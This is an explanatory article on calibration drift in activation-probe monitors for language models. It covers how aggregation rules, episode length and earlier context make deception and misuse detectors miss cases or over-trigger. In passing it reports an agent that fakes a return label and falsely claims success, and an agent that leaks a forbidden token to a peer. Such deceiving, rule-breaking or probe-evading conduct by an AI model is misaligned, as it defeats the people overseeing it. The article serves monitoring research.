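# Calibration drift in activation probes on long agent episodes and in unfamiliar environments

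## What a probe score means and how it can drift

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations for some property, such as whether the model is deceiving its user. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already produces as it processes text. Google DeepMind runs them on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

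A monitor built on a probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm or requests a human review. Researchers usually set it using short chats. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold so that 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception would exceed it. An operator may run the same probe on an agent that has made dozens of tool calls in an environment that the probe's training data did not cover. The scores there can have a different distribution, and if this makes the earlier calibration wrong, the change is called drift.

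### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. That vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer ℓ as

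h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream, and probes commonly take their input from it at a layer near the middle of the model.

In models that generate text from left to right, a token's activation depends on the whole preceding context because attention draws on all earlier tokens. The word "done" therefore has a different activation at the end of a two-line chat than after forty tool calls, and a probe can score the two differently.

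### From an activation to a score

A linear probe computes

s = w·x + b

Here s is the score, x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length as x, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·x measures how far the activation lies along the direction w.

The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It starts from labelled examples, say honest text (y = 0) and deceptive text (y = 1), and converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training then adjusts w and b to make the average of

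−y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

as small as possible. This penalty is close to zero when σ(s) is near the correct label and grows large when the probe is confidently wrong. The score s is also known as the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to σ(s) = 50%, and a logit of −4 to about 2%.

The deception probes in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follow this method. The researchers trained one probe per layer on the residual stream, kept the layer that best separated honest from deceptive examples in a validation set, and used the raw logit as the score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues built a probe for breaches of written rules without logistic regression. They used the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts as w, starting from ten labelled pairs.

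A probe's high accuracy shows that information about the property is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may not use this information, and that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. A correlation is enough for monitoring as long as it holds, but one found in the training chats may be weaker or absent in an agent's environment.

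A probe of this kind scores every token, but an operator wants one score for a turn or a whole episode. The rule for combining the token scores is called the aggregation, and it is commonly the mean or the maximum. The choice of rule can introduce errors. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) lists cases where the mean was wrong although the token scores looked reasonable.

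### What an agent episode contains

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or an email service. One complete run is an episode, which is made up of turns. Each turn is a single model call that ends in a reply or a tool call. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated everyday tasks, records the messages, the tool calls, their results and the agent's reports to the user. Its episodes average 16 turns.

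In one task, the user wants to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own "return label" text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Its deception can be detected only by comparing its report with a tool result from earlier in the episode.

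A transcript mixes text from the user, the tools and the model, so the operator has to decide which tokens to score. Zhang and colleagues scored only the tokens that the agent wrote and used the highest token score as the score for the episode. They obtained the activations by replay, running saved transcripts through a model. The transcripts came from a range of frontier models, but they replayed them through a single open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The activations therefore show how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the text and may differ from those of the agent that wrote it.

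### Error rates and AUROC

A threshold's false positive rate is the share of benign units that score above it, and its detection rate is the share of units with the target behaviour that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. A unit can be a token, a turn or an episode, and a false positive rate means little without its unit, because a probe that flags 1% of benign turns can flag far more than 1% of benign episodes.

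Research papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The formula doesn't include a threshold, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that this makes AUROC a poor guide to how well an alarm will perform. Operators deploy a score together with an aggregation rule and a threshold.

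Gao's tests support this. In AgentDojo, a benchmark where tool results carry planted instructions, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether an attempt would carry out the planted goal. At a threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC can also fall while results at a chosen false alarm budget improve. For a probe that predicts refusals, Gao changed the training objective to favour performance at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% budget the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a version of the objective aimed at a 5% budget made detection worse.

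### Two meanings of calibration

In medical statistics, a model is well calibrated if its estimated risks match observed event rates. By the standard test in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the event. The paper compares two models of cardiovascular risk with nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a risk threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

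A probe's σ(s) can be read as a probability only on data that resemble the training set, including in the share of positive cases. If half of the training examples were deceptive but only one episode in a thousand is deceptive in deployment, σ(s) will be far too high.

People who run probes often use "calibration" to mean only setting a threshold with a known false positive rate. For a 1% rate, the operator scores a calibration set of benign traffic that wasn't used in training and picks the value that 1% of the scores exceed. This method doesn't require probabilities or examples of deception. A change in how common deception is would make calibrated probabilities wrong, but the threshold keeps its false positive rate as long as the distribution of benign scores doesn't change.

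*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses "calibration transfer" to mean whether a threshold set on one benign dataset keeps its false positive rate on another. The test compares the share of the new dataset that scores above the threshold with the intended rate. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds intended to give a 10% false positive rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

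### Offset, lost separation and reversal

If a new context adds a vector d to an activation, a linear probe's score changes by w·d. If this change is about the same for honest and deceptive text, all scores shift together (an offset). If it differs, the two classes may overlap more (lost separation) or swap order (reversal).

In this invented example, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is −4 for benign responses and 0 for deceptive ones. A threshold of −1.67 gives a false positive rate of 1% and detects about 95% of the deceptive responses. The table shows what happens if the scores change and the threshold stays the same.

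| Change in the invented scores | False positive rate (responses) | Detection rate (responses) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Offset: every score rises by 1 | 9% | more than 99% | 0.998 |
| Offset: every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |
| Lost separation: deceptive mean falls to −2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Reversal: the two means swap | 95% | 1% | 0.002 |

With 10,000 benign responses a day, the upward offset raises the number of false alarms from 100 to more than 900, which reviewers will notice. The downward offset is easier to miss, because false alarms almost disappear while the share of undetected deception grows from about 5% to 25%. AUROC stays near 0.998 in both cases, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC cannot show this failure. Anyone who has measured the offset can easily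 correct for it by moving the threshold by the same amount or subtracting the offset from the scores.

Medicine has long records of drift that is close to a pure offset. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001 its average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its ranking of patients, measured by AUROC, showed no systematic decline over the decade. The paper calls this kind of change calibration drift and notes that calibration is typically more fragile than ranking.

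When Sadhu and colleagues applied a probe direction to datasets not used to build it, the mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they calibrated on each dataset's own examples. The direction still carried some signal, but the threshold did not transfer, and keeping it fixed across domains pushed false positive rates as high as 77% to 94%. They therefore reuse the direction and set a new threshold for each domain. This corrects for the shift in scores but cannot recover the lost ranking accuracy.

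Changing the threshold cannot restore lost separation. In the invented example, returning to 95% detection would cause false alarms on about 36% of benign responses. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a real case in which five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of closely matched examples. Choosing new thresholds from labelled matched pairs still left substantial error. Restoring separation requires retraining the probe on data from the new setting or using a different layer or design, and these work only if the activations still contain the distinction the probe is meant to detect. This form of drift is also harder to notice. In the table, the false positive rate stays at 1% while most deception goes undetected, so an operator who checks only benign traffic would find nothing wrong.

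Reversal is worse, because a higher score then points to the wrong class. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 model. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of inverted answers, non-factual answers scored as more factual than the true ones. Flipping the sign of the score would fail in the longer role-play conversations they tested, because answers about the topic of conversation swapped order there and answers to generic questions mostly did not. The operator has to retrain a reversed probe on the contexts that reverse it or stop relying on it in those contexts.

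A visible change does not always mean that a model must be replaced. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry, distinguishes level drift, which a new baseline risk corrects, from structural drift, which requires a new model. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, but the model as a whole still ranked patients as well as before, and only its baseline had moved.

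## How the length of an episode changes its score

An operator compares the threshold with an aggregated score. Most aggregation rules give different results for long and short texts, even when the token scores follow the same distribution. A threshold that suits chats of a few hundred tokens can be wrong for an agent episode of 100,000 tokens purely because the episode is longer.

In the formulas below, s_t is the score of token t and n is the number of tokens in the text. The simplest rule uses only the last token's score. The result does not depend directly on length, but it depends entirely on one activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule, the mean, and a weighted average with learned weights.

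### The mean dilutes a short signal

The mean is

(1/n) Σ s_t

In an invented text of 100 tokens, fifty belong to a deceptive statement and score +6, and the other fifty score −2, so the mean is +2. If the fifty deceptive tokens are instead part of an episode of 100,000 tokens in which all the others score −2, the mean is −1.996, only 0.004 above the score of an episode with no deception.

If k of a text's n tokens score a and the rest score b, the mean score is b + (k/n)(a − b). At a threshold of 0, the fifty deceptive tokens raise an alarm only if the text has fewer than 200 tokens. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the average scores of benign episodes normally differ by far more than 0.004.

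As episodes get longer, the probe misses more positive cases but also raises fewer false alarms. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so the scores of long benign texts cluster around their typical value, and hardly any reach a threshold chosen on short texts.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem when they built probes for requests about biological weapons, described in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They note that mean probes do worse on long inputs because the dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the context. Their mean probe performed worse than even the smallest separate classifier model they tested. Length doesn't dilute the mean when a property runs through the whole text. If half the tokens score +6 and half score −2, the mean is +2 at any length.

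### The maximum rises with length

Under the maximum, max_t s_t, the deceptive text in the example scores +6 at both lengths. But longer benign text tends to score higher, because each additional token is another chance of an unusually high score.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the size of this effect. If the n token scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the expected maximum is about

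(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

for n between 2 and 100 million. This gives 2.5 for 100 tokens, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. By their companion formula, the standard deviation of the maximum falls from 0.43 for 100 tokens to 0.25 for a million, so nearly all benign texts move up together.

This seemingly modest rise has a large effect on false positives. In this invented setting, 1% of benign texts of 100 tokens exceed a threshold of 3.72. Each token has a probability p of about 1 in 10,000 of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one of n independent tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance is 63% for a benign text of 10,000 tokens and practically 100% for one of a million tokens.

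Real token scores are correlated, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the expected maximum grows more slowly with length. If scores came in blocks of fifty identical values, 10,000 tokens would contain only 200 independent scores, and the expected maximum would be 2.7 instead of 3.9. According to Gao, the chance of at least one crossing lies between p and np, capped at 1, under any form of dependence. With p at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 tokens, that range is 0.01% to 100%, so an operator has to measure the rate on long benign texts. False alarms accumulate over the turns of an episode in the same way. Real scores also may not be normally distributed, and if a few kinds of token have extreme scores, the maximum can grow faster than in the example.

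The maximum also never falls as an episode continues. If one token in turn 3 gets a spuriously high score, the episode's score stays at least that high until the end, whereas a mean would gradually fall back.

### Averages over short windows

Several rules combine the two ideas by averaging over a few neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average. The maximum of rolling means, with a window of w tokens, is

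max_t (1/w)(s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t)

Averaging scores over a window of w tokens before taking the maximum lowers isolated spikes, while a run of at least w high-scoring tokens keeps its full score however long the episode becomes. If token scores are independent and standard normal, an average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the highest such average among a million tokens is about 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 4.9 for the highest single token. The score of benign text still grows with length, but it stays much further below the score of a sustained signal than it would without averaging. Correlation between neighbouring tokens reduces this advantage because averaging then removes less of the noise.

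The exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent tokens more weight:

EMA_t = α s_t + (1 − α) EMA_(t−1), with EMA_0 = 0

The final score is the highest value that EMA_t reaches. Cunningham and colleagues proposed this rule as a remedy for dilution and set α to 0.5, so the current token has a weight of one half, the previous one a quarter, and so on. Three consecutive tokens at +6 raise the average from −2 to +5. Because the average depends mostly on the last few tokens, the rule behaves much like a plain maximum.

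Two versions of the average are in use. Cunningham and colleagues first convert each token score to a number between 0 and 1, so one token can raise the average by at most 0.5. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, so a single token scoring +20 contributes 10 to the average. False positive rates measured with one version are weak evidence of the rates for the other.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, uses both kinds of average. Training uses rolling means of the probe's scores over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole text. In operation, the system uses an EMA, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. The paper's comparisons of probe designs use data truncated at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how the design behaves on longer texts.

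In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) average the probe's scores within each 16-token window, then average the eight highest window means, so that one technical term in a harmless conversation cannot trigger an alarm by itself. This method and a training penalty on uneven scores in benign texts together raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes.

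It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the aggregation alone. On chemical-weapons data with Llama 3.1, the new rule without the penalty improved a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, but with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The eight windows can also overlap almost completely, so 23 high-scoring tokens in a row can fill all eight. And the eight highest windows score higher in longer texts, just as the single highest window does. He and colleagues report that their probe still deteriorates in long benign conversations full of specialist terms, where sustained technical discussion can resemble malicious planning.

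### Learned weights and MultiMax

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first converts each activation into a vector y_t. The probe then computes

Σ exp(q·y_t)(v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t)

The probe uses a learned vector v to score each token and a learned vector q to compute the token's weight, with an exponential weighting called softmax. A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results.

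Learned weights delay dilution but do not prevent it. If q·y_t is 4 higher for the fifty tokens at +6 in the earlier example than for the others, each of the fifty gets about 55 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the text of 100 tokens, the weighted average is then +5.9. In the episode of 100,000 tokens, the fifty tokens together have less than 3% of the total weight, and the average is −1.8. Keeping half of the weight on them in that episode would require a difference of 7.6. The required difference grows with the logarithm of the length, and training only on short texts does not require a probe to learn such a large one.

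An operator can update an attention probe during an episode without storing old activations. If A_n is the weighted average after n tokens and v_n is short for v·y_n, the rule is

A_n = A_(n−1) + β_n (v_n − A_(n−1))

where β_n is the new token's weight divided by the sum of all weights so far. Only this average and the logarithm of that sum have to stay in memory for each head. The formula also makes the effect on agents easy to see. The sum can only grow, so a deceptive sentence in turn 40 moves the running score less than the same sentence would in turn 2.

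Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. It replaces the weighted average in each head with a maximum:

Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

where v_h is the score vector of head h. Benign text cannot dilute the signal, but now every head's maximum grows with length and the growth adds up. With 20 heads and independent standard normal scores, the expected score of a benign text rises from about 50 for 100 tokens to about 97 for a million, while benign texts of 100 tokens differ from one another by only about 2 (one standard deviation). The heads of a real probe are correlated and would drift less than this.

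Their other design also uses several heads. It averages within a sliding window of ten tokens, using learned attention weights, and takes the highest window average.

### Short benchmarks favour the rules that dilute

On short texts, the rules that should be prone to dilution often perform best. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules for recognising conversations that could lead to significant harm. The best were attention, the mean, and a softmax average weighted by the probe's own scores. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close to them only on a set of medical dialogues, and the last token consistently performed badly.

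McKenzie et al. explain this by noting that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. Length probably matters too. He et al., who reuse these datasets, report an average of about 300 tokens per conversation, which is short enough to limit dilution.

Kramár and colleagues also tested probes on short data, using open text-classification datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source. The median AUROCs of attention and MultiMax probes differed by less than 0.01, so an operator relying on this kind of benchmark would have no reason to avoid a probe that will fail on long episodes.

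### The Gemini study

In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues published a direct test of how probes perform on much longer texts when the threshold stays the same. Their probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

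For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting values and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set of short prompts. They used the same data to choose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which the false positive rate on ordinary benign prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team built the benign ones by placing related code from public repositories before or after real coding requests. They built the long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table shows the results for both lengths at the threshold chosen for each probe, with false positive rates given per prompt.

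| Probe design | Short attacks missed | False positives, short | Long attacks missed | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Softmax attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

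On short prompts, the six probes perform similarly. On long prompts, the mean probe and the attention probe trained only on short data miss most or nearly all attacks, while the EMA and MultiMax probes catch nearly all of them but raise many more false alarms. The rolling-mean attention probe avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments.

The two linear probes come closest to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule, because the team trained them the same way and only afterwards combined their token scores differently. Replacing the mean with an EMA reduced missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised false positives from 0.5% to 13.6%. The team made a similar change to an attention probe, keeping its softmax training but using a maximum in operation. Missed long attacks fell from 87.9% to zero, and false positives rose from zero to 44.0%.

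Attacks at the start of the prompt also help separate the effect of aggregation from the effect of context. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, code that follows the harmful request cannot change the request's activations. The request's token scores are therefore the same as in a short prompt, and only the aggregation can make the probe miss it. The published rates pool all three positions, but a probe that misses 99.1% of all long attacks must also miss nearly all of those at the start, unless very few attacks were placed there.

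The paper's description of attention probes is inconsistent with its results. The text of the 10 February 2026 version still introduces MultiMax as a remedy for "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. In the results table, however, the attention probe has no false positives on long benign prompts and a miss rate of 87.9%. With thresholds chosen by a different weighting, it again has no false positives, and the miss rate is 92.2%. The problem is dilution, which the passage introducing MultiMax also says it prevents.

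That second set of results also shows how much the exact rates depend on the threshold. For these results, the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their former weight, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax probe's false positive rate on long prompts fell from 82.1% to 23.4%, which is still far too high for most uses. The rolling-mean attention probe flagged only 0.4% of long benign prompts but missed 10.0% of long attacks, up from 3.0%, while the mean probe missed all the long attacks.

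The test sets were fairly small. There were 812 long benign prompts, so a 1.2% false-alarm rate means ten false alarms. The team removed long attacks whose underlying request also appeared in the training data. Most of the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers out of 231, which suggests that 231 attacks remained. If so, the rolling-mean attention probe missed seven, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6%. The sample is large enough to distinguish a 3% miss rate from an 88% one, but too small to rank the better designs.

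Random starting values also matter, particularly for probes that use the MultiMax rule in operation, whose test errors varied widely between training runs. On long prompts, the standard MultiMax probe had a false positive rate of 7.8%, compared with 82.1% for the version with 20 heads. Extra heads should increase drift, but one selected probe of each kind is not enough to estimate by how much.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 variants and arrived at designs that resemble MultiMax. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long benign prompts. However, the search used error rates on long prompts as feedback, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long texts when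 none were used to develop it.

Length also affected language models that classified the prompts directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team also tested as a second stage behind the probe, missed 6.1% of long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of long attacks and 11.4% of short ones.

### What training on long texts costs

The last row of the table shows that softmax attention can work on long prompts. When the training data included long examples, the share of long attacks missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. This fits the way the weights are calculated, since training on long examples favors probes that give harmful tokens a much larger share of the weight.

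Training on long data cost 22 times as much as training on short data. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in accelerator memory, so the team had to build a system that moved them in and out during training. The long-trained probe's weighted error over all test sets was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-mean attention probe, which had trained only on short data. With such small test sets, this difference does not justify the cost. The long-trained probe's rates also do not match whole numbers out of 231 and 812, so the team may have tested it on a somewhat different set.

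The factor of 22 applies to prompts close to a million tokens long. An operator whose episodes run to 50,000 tokens has far less data to store and move, so could reasonably expect a smaller increase.

### How far the results apply to agents

Kramár and colleagues monitored only the input to a model, not the text it wrote, and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an agent's run. An operator who checks the score after every turn would get different results from the same rule. The running average may cross the threshold in turn 2, while the episode is still short, even if later turns dilute it. But checking every turn means using the highest of many running averages, which grows with the length of the episode, though less than a plain maximum does.

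Their target was also misuse, which appears in text differently from deception. Each long attack contained an explicit harmful request in one place, which suits a rule that looks for a short stretch of high scores. An agent's false claim in its final report may be just as compact. But if the deception consists of small omissions over many turns, there may be no single window that stands out, and the study did not test that case.

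The padding also differs, since public code is probably an easier background than the emails, logs and search results in an agent episode, at least if these deal with the subject the probe was trained to detect. In the study's other tests, on benign multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the EMA probe had a false positive rate of 75.4% per conversation and the rolling-mean attention probe 11.5%. Both rates were far higher than on the million-token code prompts, which suggests that the choice of padding matters a lot.

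The study compares only two lengths, under 10,000 tokens and around 900,000, so it cannot show where each design starts to fail. Most agent episodes fall between these lengths or near the lower one. The formula for the mean suggests that it starts to fail early, since fifty strong tokens are already too few in a text of a few hundred. Operators can limit the effect of length by aggregating within each turn, because turns vary less in length than whole episodes do, but earlier context can still change the token scores.

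## How earlier turns, tool results and new environments change scores

A probe can score the same words differently after an argument, after a tool result or in an unfamiliar environment. No aggregation rule can correct for this, because the token scores themselves have changed.

Researchers can measure the effect by keeping the scored token fixed and changing only what comes before it. Lampinen and colleagues, whose opposite-day test reversed a factuality direction in Gemma 3, published such an experiment in January 2026.

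### The same answer after different conversations

The team worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Topic questions concern the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Both sets are balanced between questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no.

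To score a question, they added it to the end of a conversation, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. The probe therefore scores the true and the false answer, whichever one Gemma would have given. They trained it by logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and summarised its scores as a margin:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

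Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the order has reversed. An offset shared by both scores cancels out in the subtraction, so the margin can only be used to detect lost separation and reversal.

The opposite-day instruction alone made the factual and non-factual answers much less separated, and two examples of inverted answers then reversed which group scored higher. A direction for ethical versus unethical answers reversed in the same way.

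Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. The first direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary chats is nearly always the true one. To rule this out, the team retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the generic questions included, so that its direction had to track the truth in both settings. They used this more robust probe for the conversations that follow.

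One was part of a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered each set of questions correctly in each context.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
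|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe's scores followed much the same pattern, with a negative margin only for questions on the conversation's topic. In the consciousness conversation, all answers also shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side. Training the probe on one context that reverses the scores had not prevented reversals in two others.

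Generic test questions can therefore mislead someone who checks a probe deep in an episode. Here, they would have suggested that the probe still worked, even though it had failed on the subject of the conversation.

The team took both conversations from transcripts written elsewhere and replayed them as though Gemma had produced its side. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close as possible to the original, the topic questions reversed in much the same way. Replay is therefore a reasonable way to look for this kind of drift, though the comparison covers only one conversation.

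The scores can also change quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Another test added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin recovered substantially but did not become positive again. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Asking an agent to review its own work is therefore likely to change the scores.

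Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and that has the same name as the tested model, changed them somewhat more. So false or fanciful text alone does not explain the reversals.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. The smaller model may make less use of its context. An operator who tests a probe on a small stand-in model could therefore underestimate the drift in a larger one. Qwen3 14B, from another model family, reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no prior conversation, so the team could not use it for the longer tests.

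Choosing another layer would not have helped much, because the reversals appeared at the first layers where factuality was readable and persisted through the later ones. An unsupervised method for finding a truth direction did worse, often scoring below chance on generic questions after a conversation.

### Role-play as an explanation

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. This would explain why the scores swing with each speaker in a debate, why it hardly matters who wrote the transcript, and why an openly fictional story has little effect.

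Role-play does not always change a truth probe's scores, however. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompts, in-context examples and fine-tuning can all make models speak as historical figures without substantially changing truth-probe scores. Scores shifted more under emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. The two studies used different personas, questions and probes, any of which may explain why their results differ. A role can reverse a probe's scores, but an operator can only find out whether a particular role does so by testing the probe on that role.

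The evidence from Gemma also has acknowledged limits. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so the researchers tested only a few conversations and concepts. They measured activations after the answer had appeared, so it is hard to tell whether these activations influence the model's behavior. Asking the test question may itself have changed the model's role. The researchers also did not establish the mechanism behind the reversals. Finally, they chose dramatic conversations, and an agent that spends forty turns fixing a build script is under much less pressure to adopt a strange persona.

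### What a tool result does to the next score

Agents take in much of their context through tools, and the best evidence on how this affects scores comes from an experiment on leaked secrets. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, placed two agents in a simulated workspace. The target agent had to read a configuration file and write a short status report. The file contained a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and the operator's rule forbade copying it anywhere else. The other agent, the peer, needed the secret and asked for it for up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the target refused for four rounds, then posted the token after the peer described the request as a standard handoff between agents.

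The six such scenarios are built from one template and run on two target models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. A round can contain several turns. The main probe is meant to identify the turn whose output will contain the secret. It is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the target's input, so it produces a score before the target writes anything in that turn. Raghav obtained the activations by replaying the saved prompts through the open weights.

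The AUROC compares a leaking turn only with turns from the same scenario and round, because leaks tend to come early and a probe could otherwise score well by detecting early rounds. Scoring starts only after the target has read the secret, so a probe can't score well just by detecting whether the read has happened. Raghav trained a probe that perfectly distinguished turns before the read from turns after it, so this single tool result had clearly changed the activations in later turns.

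On Qwen3-32B test episodes, the main probe reached an AUROC of 0.98. The threshold came from control episodes, in which the peer never asks for the secret, and 5% of control turns exceeded it. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking turns. It also flagged 5.5% of turns in episodes where the target never gave in, and 59% of those episodes had at least one flagged turn. On gpt-oss-20b, the same kind of probe reached 0.82. A probe on the model's private reasoning reached 0.91, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.99 because there were only 26 leaking turns.

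The signal appears late. On development episodes, the AUROC for predicting whether the next turn would leak was 0.75 for Qwen3-32B and 0.62 for gpt-oss-20b. For predicting whether the episode would ever leak, it was 0.53 and 0.61, close to chance.

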